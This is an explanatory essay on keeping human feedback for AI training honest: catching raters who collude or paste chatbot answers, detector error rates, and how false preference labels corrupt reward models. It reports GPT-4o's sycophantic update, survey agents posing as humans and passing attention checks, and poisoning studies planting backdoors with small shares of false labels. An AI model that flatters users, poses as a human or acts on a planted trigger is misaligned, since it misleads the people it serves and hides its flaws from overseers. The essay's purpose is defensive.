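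Delaying test results also helps, because raters who learn immediately whether they passed can warn others about the test. But honest raters then have to wait for feedback too. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) reviews evidence that feedback improves people's work and that its timing matters. A company can give immediate feedback on practice questions and withhold the results of live tests until it has retired the test questions.

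### Forums and appeals

Raters who talk to one another are usually not colluding. They use forums to ask what an unclear instruction means, warn others about clients who don't pay and check whether a platform is down. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention Turkopticon, a tool that helps workers avoid substandard tasks, and research in which people did better work after feedback from peers in an organised group. A ban on all contact would lose these benefits and probably drive the conversations into private chats. It makes more sense to forbid sharing answers and test questions, and to provide an official place to ask about instructions. If all raters can read the replies, they are also less likely to split into groups with different misunderstandings.

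False alarms are certain at this scale, so the first response to a flag should do little harm if the flag is wrong. The company can count two suspected accounts as one rater, as KhudaBukhsh and colleagues did with groups, and lose only one opinion if the raters are innocent. Banning innocent raters takes away their income, and Scale AI's own files listed contractors it had banned by mistake.

A flagged rater needs to know roughly what the evidence is. The company can say that the account shares a device with another, or that its answers match somebody else's, without revealing its thresholds. The rater can then explain that the other account belongs to a spouse, or that the two raters trained at the same hospital. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the explanation. In the meantime, the platform should pay for work it has checked and accepted.

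If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the company can give both raters the same new questions under supervision, at the same time and in separate calls. Raters who had been copying should agree much less than before, and at least one may do badly, while specialists with the same training should still agree and be right. One person running both accounts could attend only one call, but a broker could send the two account owners, who might never have done any of the work.

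## Detecting raters who let AI do the work

Raters who don't want to do the work themselves can now copy answers from a chatbot instead of a colleague. This defeats most of the checks described so far. A pharmacist who pastes in a chatbot's opinion still has a genuine passport, a valid licence and colleagues who will vouch for her. An impostor can use the same chatbot to pass a knowledge test. If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, the impostor has a 96 percent chance of getting at least 16 of 20 gold questions right, the same as a real specialist with that accuracy.

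### What a copied judgment is worth

Suppose a company is training a chatbot that picks the better of two answers 80 percent of the time. A pharmacist picks the better one 90 percent of the time, whether or not the chatbot gets it right. Working alone, she corrects nine in ten of its mistakes. If she passes on that same chatbot's choice instead, she corrects none. Her overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 80 percent, so her gold-question scores would decline modestly even though the company no longer gets the corrections it is paying her for.

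A rater's independent judgment is useful even when the rater is less accurate than the model. This matters now that OpenAI's clinical chatbot outscores physicians on OpenAI's own test. If the chatbot were right 95 percent of the time and a pharmacist working independently were right 90 percent of the time, they would disagree on 14 percent of questions. Those questions would contain nine in ten of the chatbot's mistakes, and a second specialist could review them. If the pharmacist copied the chatbot's answers, there would be no disagreements to show which questions need review.

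Using AI also makes answers more alike. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). On a measure of similarity, summaries that seemed to come from AI scored 45.6 and the others 27.1. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that such data can look human but contain the model's distortions.

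The same experiment shows why a company might allow AI. The apparently AI-written summaries kept 40.1 percent of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2 percent for the others, so a ban may make summaries worse. But a company that wants to know what a pharmacist thinks needs her verdict before a chatbot has influenced it. She could still use a chatbot afterwards to correct the grammar of her explanation. The rating software can enforce this order by locking the verdict before the explanation box opens, although it can't detect whether she consulted a chatbot earlier.

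### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

Companies that buy human feedback often forbid raters from using AI at all. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Some of these projects employ more than ten thousand people. Contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and criticise its answers, for instance for flattering the user. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One described it as the surest way to get removed quickly and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

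According to one document, contractors who review other contractors' work must not use "GPTZero or any other AI detection tool" because these tools are unreliable. Reviewers also may not use AI themselves, including translation software and the writing assistant Grammarly. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many dashes) and very fast work, and are asked to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

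Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. When it confirms a case, it said, "we immediately remove them from the project". It gave no figures for how many people it removes or how often it accuses someone wrongly. One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The admission confirms that this dismissal was justified under the rules, but people dismissed by mistake would have received similar letters.

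The document also forbids reviewers from telling contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This is a real concern, but the rule makes it hard for an innocent contractor to respond to the suspicion. As with suspected colluders, the company could describe the evidence in general terms and offer a supervised retest.

### How common it is

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first widely discussed estimate of AI use by crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They combined keystroke records with a text classifier and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on MTurk used AI to summarise abstracts. In a later study on Prolific, they put the figure at around a third. Fewer workers might use AI on other tasks, since summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

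More recent figures vary widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected AI use in 8 percent of the Prolific responses and 83.7 percent of the MTurk responses. About 41 percent of the MTurk participants had closely related network addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

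Estimates of how many raters use AI depend heavily on what researchers count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though many may have had innocent reasons. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) instead surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 reported seeing AI-generated answers, and the most common clue was the writing style. That figure leaves out researchers who received such answers but didn't recognise the style.

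AI can also complete a survey without human help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a system that answered as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education. The system passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question asked humans to type one number and AI systems another, it gave the human answer every time.

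Westwood's results show that such systems can pass the usual checks, but not how many people use them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them a link, and agents that run an account on a managed panel by themselves. The last kind would need a credible history and would have to pass checks on devices and behaviour. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Surveys open to anyone with a link lack these protections. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one for which the researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of them.

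The best measurement so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people they supervised in person, and kept the five that people seldom failed and ordinary AI agents often failed. The five include typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Several discarded tests had failure rates above 16 percent among real people, and without the supervised group the researchers might have mistaken those people for AI.

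| Participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| Supervised in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of people in every group, AI agents would make up about 4 percent of participants on Prolific and 40 percent on MTurk. The difference between Prolific and the supervised group could also be due to chance. Some people who failed online may have pasted in answers themselves.

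*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, found even fewer agents. Its detector flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 percent on every other platform. Prolific funded the study and made the detector, and Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outside researchers can't examine it. In testing, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The flagged MTurk responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because they were poor and chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

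A company that has met its raters on video and checked their passports has less reason to worry about agents with invented identities than about real people who ask a chatbot for answers. The two newest studies are weaker on this second problem. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers, and none of these studies covered specialists hired to rate AI. Such specialists have more to lose from dismissal than survey respondents do, but they also earn far more for each task they hand to a chatbot.

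### Text detectors

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, since language models tend to choose likely words. Others learn the difference from many examples of human and AI text. The best commercial products now do well on unedited text, but Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only one of these, Pangram, could keep false accusations to 0.5 percent of human texts without losing accuracy. According to BFI's brief on the study (2025), open-source tools misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. The Decoder reports that GPTZero and Originality.ai worked well on longer passages but struggled with very short ones, so they may be less reliable on raters' explanations, which are often only a sentence or two.

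Editing causes much more trouble for detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts and on versions rewritten by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They then ran the texts through software that disguises AI writing. The table shows how many texts each detector flagged.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
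| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Recent abstracts, polished by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from recent articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| AI versions of recent abstracts, after disguise | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Nobody knows how many of the recent originals had AI help, so the second row doesn't measure false accusations. The polishing also went further than correcting grammar. Still, the pattern is bad for a rating platform, because a nurse who writes her own explanation and has a chatbot improve the English is far more likely to be flagged than a cheat who disguises a chatbot's work.

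People who write in a second language may be flagged without using AI, because they tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which detectors can mistake for a model's predictability. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which labelled nearly 98 percent of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That finding is less reassuring for a platform whose raters write short explanations than for a university.

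*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger collection of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version corrected by a human editor. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0 to 100 percent across 13 publicly available detectors. Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false alarm rate from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered MAGE's from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. The test did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so it can't show whether the best commercial products treat second-language writers fairly. It does show that a platform should try a free detector on its own raters' writing before choosing it.

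If a detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human-written texts and its errors are independent, a rater who writes 200 explanations without AI has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports the same effect among applicants who submitted several essays. It also reports that false alarms per essay rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI and the confidence threshold was lower. Requiring several flags would protect most raters, but not someone whose natural style repeatedly triggers the detector. For that person, the company could run the detector on something they wrote under supervision, and ignore its verdicts on their work if it flags that too.

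OpenAI's contractors rely on human reviewers instead, which can work if the company chooses them well. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) supports choosing reviewers with that experience. Xu and Malkin's two readers also mostly agreed with the evidence from copying and pasting, but they judged 11 of the participants it flagged to be genuine and suspected six it had not flagged. Speed was a poor clue in that survey. Suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else about six, though the difference could be due to chance.

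### When the rater only clicks

A rater who only picks the better answer leaves no text to analyse. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, tried to recognise AI from its ratings alone. Their detector describes each rated answer by features such as length, vocabulary and how confident it sounds. It learns from examples how these features affect AI and human ratings differently, then combines the evidence from a batch of ratings by the same rater.

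The researchers measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. On comparisons between two answers, the score was 63.9 for a single judgment and 85.0 for batches of 16. When the ratings were reduced to show only which answer was better, and not by how much, the score fell from 72.9 to 57.7. Detection was nearly perfect when judges scored several qualities separately, such as the soundness and novelty of a scientific paper. A company therefore has a reason to ask for several scores even if it trains the reward model only on which answer won.

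This method will probably get weaker. Models that people like better were harder to tell from human judges, and mixing the ratings of ten models cut one of the near-perfect scores from 99.8 to 66.9. A rater can also use a model that the detector has never seen.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, detect AI use by adapting peer prediction, which scores raters by comparing their answers with one another's. Ordinary versions can pay two raters more for copying the same chatbot than they would pay two specialists. The new method measures how much raters agree beyond what the chatbot's answers explain.

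Suppose a chatbot chooses between two answers and is right 80 percent of the time, and the company looks only at questions on which the chatbot chose the first answer. Two specialists who are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of these questions. Given how often each picks the first answer, they would agree on about 62 percent by chance, so the extra agreement must come from knowledge the chatbot lacks. A rater who copies the chatbot always picks the first answer, and so agrees with a specialist exactly as often as expected by chance. This test requires answers from a model similar to the one the rater used. A rater who copies a better model will look like a specialist, because that model's answers will reflect knowledge the company's chatbot lacks.

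### Requests and pledges

The simplest countermeasure is to ask raters not to use AI. In the experiment with medical abstracts, asking lowered estimated use from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. Also showing the text as an image, so that workers couldn't copy it, lowered it to 15.9 percent. Xu and Malkin had 50 Prolific participants agree to work without AI and suspected none of them of using it. They suspected four people in the group that had made no promise, but that difference is too small to rule out chance.

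Only 11 of the 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught with their most reliable clues later admitted using AI. A pledge not to use AI covers ratings made by clicking as well as written answers, but it doesn't reveal who broke it.

Surprisingly, pledges do affect AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents to complete the survey that requested human answers. Gemini and Claude refused every time, and Perplexity finished seven of 30 attempts but never pledged that it wasn't using AI. This protection depends on what developers train their agents to refuse, and Westwood's system shows that suitable instructions can bypass it.

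### Typing, timing and screens

Records of copying and pasting are much better evidence. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who had copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every open question. These flags, together with participants' own admissions, caught everyone the researchers had suspected after reading the data closely. But nobody knows for certain which participants used AI, so the researchers could not calculate an error rate.

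Blocking copying and pasting works less well than watching for it. When both were blocked on MTurk, 29.4 percent of the answers were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies, and 13.7 percent of participants left no keystroke records, probably because they had disabled the software. At least 27.5 percent of participants may still have used AI, and the block removed the best evidence for identifying them.

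In the seven-platform study, typing patterns were the most effective test. They flagged none of the supervised people and every agent working alone from general instructions, but only 63 percent of the surveys that people completed together with one of the agents. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed them. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues therefore consider it too expensive to be worthwhile. It could be worthwhile in expert rating, where a specialist paid Mercor's average of $106 an hour earns about $40 in 22.5 minutes.

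Raters who only click to choose an answer leave little evidence of whether they used AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else. They switched browser tabs more often, but tab switching alone produced many false alarms and missed many AI users. A conscientious pharmacist who looks up a dose also switches tabs. Choosing between two long answers in four seconds is strong evidence of carelessness, but a rater who waits for a chatbot takes as long as one who reads the answers.

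Screen recording can show a chatbot in use even if the rater only clicks. Xu and Malkin recommend it as a last resort, along with locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams, but they tested neither. Neither method detects a chatbot on a second device. Both depend less than text detectors on how well models write, so they should stay useful for longer. But a recording also captures private messages and anything else on the screen, which could lead to more complaints like those against Outlier.

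### Live questions and supervised sessions

A company can also ask raters to explain their work. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation before punishing anyone, but they did not test how well this works. A written explanation proves little, because Westwood's system could explain its answers too. The company should instead ask for the explanation in a live conversation soon after the work, while the rater should still remember it.

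Live questions are especially useful for checking raters who only click, because those raters otherwise leave no evidence of how they chose. The interviewer might show a pharmacist a pair of responses she rated that morning, ask what decided it, then halve the patient's weight and ask whether her choice would change. An impostor who had copied a chatbot's answer would struggle, but a real pharmacist who had copied it might improvise a good explanation. Live questions are therefore better at detecting people who lack expertise than experts who let AI do the work. They will also become less reliable as chatbots get better at feeding people answers quickly and unnoticed, which is already a problem in job interviews.

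Supervising raters in person, with phones put away, prevents nearly all AI use and will stay effective longer than other methods, but few companies can afford it for all their work. They can instead supervise some sessions and compare the results with work done at home. If a rater gets 90 percent of gold questions right at home but only 60 percent of 50 questions under supervision, luck can't explain the gap and nerves probably don't either. A specialist who copies from AI out of laziness would show no gap, because she can do the work herself when she has to.

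To catch a rater who copies a chatbot's answers, a company can add gold questions that current chatbots get wrong. A rater who gets 85 percent of these right on her own has a 97 percent chance of getting at least three out of five right, while one who always copies a chatbot that gets them wrong will get none. This works even when raters only click on an answer, and it needs no monitoring software. But the company has to test the questions on several models and replace them whenever a new model can answer them, and suitable questions will get harder to find. It should also have independent specialists confirm each answer first, to avoid the kind of errors found in Humanity's Last Exam.

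## What undetected false feedback does to a model

Some false ratings will get past every check described so far. The harm they do depends on their pattern as well as their number. A tired pharmacist occasionally clicks the wrong answer, on no particular subject. Impostors who all prefer the more confident answer err in the same direction. A saboteur can lie about one subject and rate everything else honestly.

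Suppose a company collects 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern one narrow subject, such as the dose of a rarely used drug. Honest raters prefer the better answer on this subject 80 percent of the time. Saboteurs then reverse 60 of the 100 labels. Measured support for the better answer becomes

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

Only 0.6 percent of all labels are false, but the reward model now learns to score the worse answer higher. If the same 60 reversals were spread randomly across the 10,000 labels, on average fewer than one would concern the drug, and support for the better answer would be 79.6 percent. Random reversals shrink the better answer's lead in reward score from 1.39 points to 1.36, while the targeted ones put it 0.24 points behind. Saboteurs who always vote for the worse answer, rather than reversing an honest rater's choice, need only 38 of the 100 labels about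 the drug to make the model score the worse answer higher.

This calculation treats the subject on its own. A real reward model also learns from the other 9,900 comparisons. What it learns about similar drugs could correct the error, or the error could spread to its judgments about those drugs.

The company would struggle to notice the change. A test with 1,000 comparisons would include about ten on the drug. Even if the reward model reversed its preference on all ten, its measured accuracy would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points.

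### Random errors

If a share *ε* of labels is reversed at random, support *p* for the better answer becomes *p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε*. This stays above 50 percent as long as *ε* is below one half. Reversing 30 percent of labels, for example, lowers support from 80 to 62 percent. Most labels still favor the better answer, but the company needs more data to detect the preference clearly.

Experiments show the same pattern. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a model with 770 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to summarise posts and hold conversations. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves instead of building a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the score

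$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where *π* is the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, *π*₀ is the same probability before training, and *β* controls how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point.

A larger model supplied the correct preferences, and the researchers replaced between 5 and 50 percent of them with wrong ones. They then measured how often the finished model's answers beat those it gave before training. Below 30 percent false labels, each additional ten points of false labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45 percent and did harm at 50. The researchers put the share of wrong labels in the preference data that developers use at 20 to 40 percent, which is close to the range where the win rate falls fastest. A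 company whose honest raters mislabel 35 percent of the data can therefore tolerate fewer false labels from impostors than one whose honest raters mislabel 10 percent.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10 percent of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers was more sensitive, halving when 16 percent of labels were false for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, but did not train a chatbot with them. A reward model trained on 50 percent false labels picked no better than chance. Its own scores for the chosen answers still kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the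 answers were steadily improving.

Wu also chose which 30 percent of labels to reverse. Reversing the clearest comparisons did little damage, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad. In the 2024 study, however, errors concentrated on close comparisons did no more harm than random ones, probably because those labels became something like coin tosses, whereas Wu reversed every one, which teaches the model the opposite preference. Raters who are unsure about hard questions are therefore much less of a problem than raters who reliably get them wrong.

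### Errors that raters share

Collecting more labels doesn't remove an error that most raters make. Take a question on which 80 percent of pharmacists prefer the correct, cautious answer, but only 35 percent of impostors do, because the wrong answer sounds more confident. In the first section's example of screening, a single check produced a group in which one rater in three was genuine. Support for the correct answer in that group would be

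$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.80 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.35 = 0.50$$

Even after a million comparisons from these raters, the reward model would still score the two answers equally. With slightly more impostors, it would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

The best-documented case of a shared error in a deployed model involved no impostors. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly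 off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Votes from ordinary users can mislead in several ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot system in public use, found that people rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so a model trained on the votes favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. People also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where chatbots exchange thanks and compliments. The system's developers kept these votes out of direct reinforcement learning and used them only as one of several scores for ranking answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude tended to rate conversations favourably even when the conversations had the potential to disempower them. Those votes covered whole conversations,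 so they can't show whether users would have liked a better answer just as much.

To prevent this, people who can recognise the error have to judge some of the same answers, and the company has to give their judgment enough weight to overrule the majority. Confirming everyone's identity would not have prevented any of it.

### Targeted falsehoods

In most experiments with deliberately false feedback, researchers try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a particular trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater who wanted a chatbot to give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. When 0.5 percent of the comparisons were false, the reward model's accuracy on messages with the trigger fell from about 75 to 44 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary messages did not fall,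 so a normal test would have missed the problem.

The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt, because during reinforcement learning it writes new answers that the saboteur neither chooses nor labels. About 5 percent of the comparisons had to be false for the backdoor to survive this stage. The experiment assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same questions in both stages of training.

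DPO has no such second stage, which may explain why later attacks on it needed less false data. *SAFER* (2025) describes work from 2024 in which 0.5 percent of false preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and other work in which reversing 0.3 percent of labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that on a benchmark called PoisonBench, the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of false data, so going from 1 to 2 percent would add about as much as going from 5 to 10.

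In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could write messages and vote on the replies but could not write the replies. They tried to teach a model that an invented animal exists, to make it write insecure code and to spread false financial news. Two other studies altered preference data directly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried to make models express hostility to AI when a message touched on that subject, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tried to produce traits such as flattery, stiff formality or constant mentions of goblins.

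| Study | Model | False share | Effect on preferences | Effect on what the finished model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.5% | Reward model often prefers harmful answers after the trigger | None |
| Rando and Tramèr | 7 and 13 billion | 5% | Stronger | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr, one topic only | 7 billion | 3% | Similar | Harmful answers, mainly on that topic |
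| Hillel and colleagues, invented animal | 7 billion | 10% of 2,000 | Chooses the false statement 51–65% of the time, up from 5% | Almost none |
| Hillel and colleagues, insecure code | 7 billion | 10% of 2,000 | Chooses insecure code 53% of the time | Insecure code in 60% of programs |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Pythia and Qwen models | 10% | Prefers the planted answer in 98.7–99.6% of pairs | Partial |
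| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | 8 billion | About 5% | Not measured separately | The planted trait |

The last two columns often differ because a model can learn to prefer a false statement in a multiple-choice test and still give the true answer to an open question. Even when half of 10,000 votes were false, the model in *LLM Hypnosis* gave false answers to open questions only 16 percent of the time. Making the model write insecure code was easier, probably because it could already do this and only had to do it more often. The effect also depended on the training method. Most of these tests used a method that learns from single votes. With DPO, the false statement gained only about 11 percent in multiple choice. The models in these experiments are all small by current standards, and commercial developers may filter votes in ways that the experiments did not.

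Researchers disagree about whether the number of false labels matters more than their share. In *LLM Hypnosis*, adding 100 false votes to 10,000 honest ones raised how often the model chose false financial news from 34 to 73 percent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added 250 false documents to the ordinary text used to train models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This planted a backdoor in every model, though the false documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The number also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on example answers, which they note often come from outside contractors. Rando and Tramèr, however, got a weaker backdoor from training a chatbot twice on data with 3 percent false comparisons than from training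 it once on data with 5 percent, even though training twice exposed it to more false examples. In a separate test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor.

The subject of the honest data may be part of the answer. In the example with the rare drug, 90,000 more honest labels on other subjects would leave support for the better answer at 44 percent. Adding 21 honest labels on the drug itself would restore a majority, although 620 would be needed to bring support back to 75 percent. A company can therefore repair a narrow falsehood with few labels if it finds the subject, and should have its trusted specialists check labels from every subject instead of a random sample of all labels.

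### A rater who chose the worst answers

One contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox at 404 Media that they had sabotaged the work. They would either pay no attention and choose at random or "purposely choose the *[worst]* output". They felt guilty about the job at first and weren't sure how much difference the sabotage made when hundreds of other people rated the same material.

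The contractor's doubt is reasonable for general sabotage. If one rater in 300 always chose the worse answer and all raters did equal amounts of work, support for the better answer would fall from 80 percent to 79.7 percent. The effect would be far larger if that person were one of only three raters for some subject.

This single anonymous account can't show how common sabotage is. Cox's article invited contractors to get in touch, and people with a grievance or a confession are more likely to do so than people who just do their job. But saboteurs who fear losing their income have good reason to say nothing. There is also no record of the person's ratings to check the story against.

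Companies could better estimate how many raters choose wrong answers on purpose by using results they already have. On 20 easy gold questions with two options each, someone who guesses has about a 2 percent chance of getting five or fewer right. For someone who picks the worse answer half the time and guesses otherwise, the chance is 62 percent. If far more than 2 percent of a platform's inattentive raters scored this badly, some of them must be choosing wrong answers on purpose. The estimate would be a minimum, because a careful saboteur would answer easy questions correctly.

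### Capping each rater's influence

A company can limit the damage from saboteurs without knowing who they are by capping how many labels any one rater supplies. Suppose that no rater provides more than a share *c* of the labels on a subject, and that *m* saboteurs always vote for the worse answer. Support for the better answer is then at least

$$p\,(1 - mc)$$

and with *p* at 80 percent, the saboteurs need more than 37.5 percent of the labels to reverse the preference. If 20 raters share the subject equally, that takes eight saboteurs. If the company has only five pharmacists, two are enough.

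The cap on each person's share of the labels has to apply to each subject separately. A limit of 1 percent of all 10,000 labels would let one person provide all 100 labels about the rare drug. Caps on specialist subjects are expensive because qualified people are scarce, which also makes collusion hard to prevent, and the company has to find 20 of them where five could have done the work.

### Training that tolerates errors

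Another approach changes how the model learns. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the assumption that each label has the same chance *ε* of being reversed. Let *L* be the usual training loss for a comparison as recorded, and *L*′ the loss if its label were the other way round. They replace *L* with

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

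The subtraction cancels the average effect of the false labels. If the true label gives a loss of *a* and the false one *b*, the expected value of the new loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)a - \varepsilon b\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)b - \varepsilon a\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = a$$

With this method, the model learns, on average, as if every label were true. But false labels still weaken the training signal, so the method's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*ε*), where *ε* is the share of labels that are false. Matching the accuracy of clean data takes 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as many comparisons, which is about 1.6 times as many with 10 percent false labels and 25 times as many with 40 percent.

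In one test, a small language model was trained to write positive film reviews using data with 40 percent of the labels reversed. With this correction, it scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as with clean data, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. Applying the correction to a reward model before reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

The correction does not help against a targeted falsehood. It changes measured support *q* to (*q* − *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*). With *ε* at 0.6 percent, it would restore the randomly damaged 79.6 percent to 80 percent. But it would lower the 44 percent on the rare drug to 43.9 percent, which is slightly worse, because the method assumes that errors are as rare on that subject as everywhere else.

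Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence against deliberate reversals. It uses a property of simple models that score an answer by adding up weighted features. For such a model, reversing a comparison always changes the direction of training by the same amount,

$$s = \beta\, \lVert \psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2) \rVert$$

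where *ψ* lists the features of an answer. The amount depends on how different the two answers are and not on which one the rater chose. The company can therefore calculate before training which comparisons would do most damage if they were false, and drop the *K* most influential ones or give them less weight. It doesn't have to guess which labels are lies.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons, 30 percent of them reversed, and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on true labels. When an attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, dropping them cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose reversals to steer the model toward a particular goal, the method did only 9 percent better than a similar one that drops nothing. The method also throws away good data, including comparisons between very different answers, which may be the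 most useful for training. When few labels are false, this loss can outweigh the benefit. The guarantee holds only if *K* is at least as large as the number of false labels, which the company has to estimate.

### Learning that gives raters no reason to lie

Some raters might misreport their preferences to change how the model behaves. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods lack this property. In the worst case, a single rater can make the result almost as bad as possible for the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

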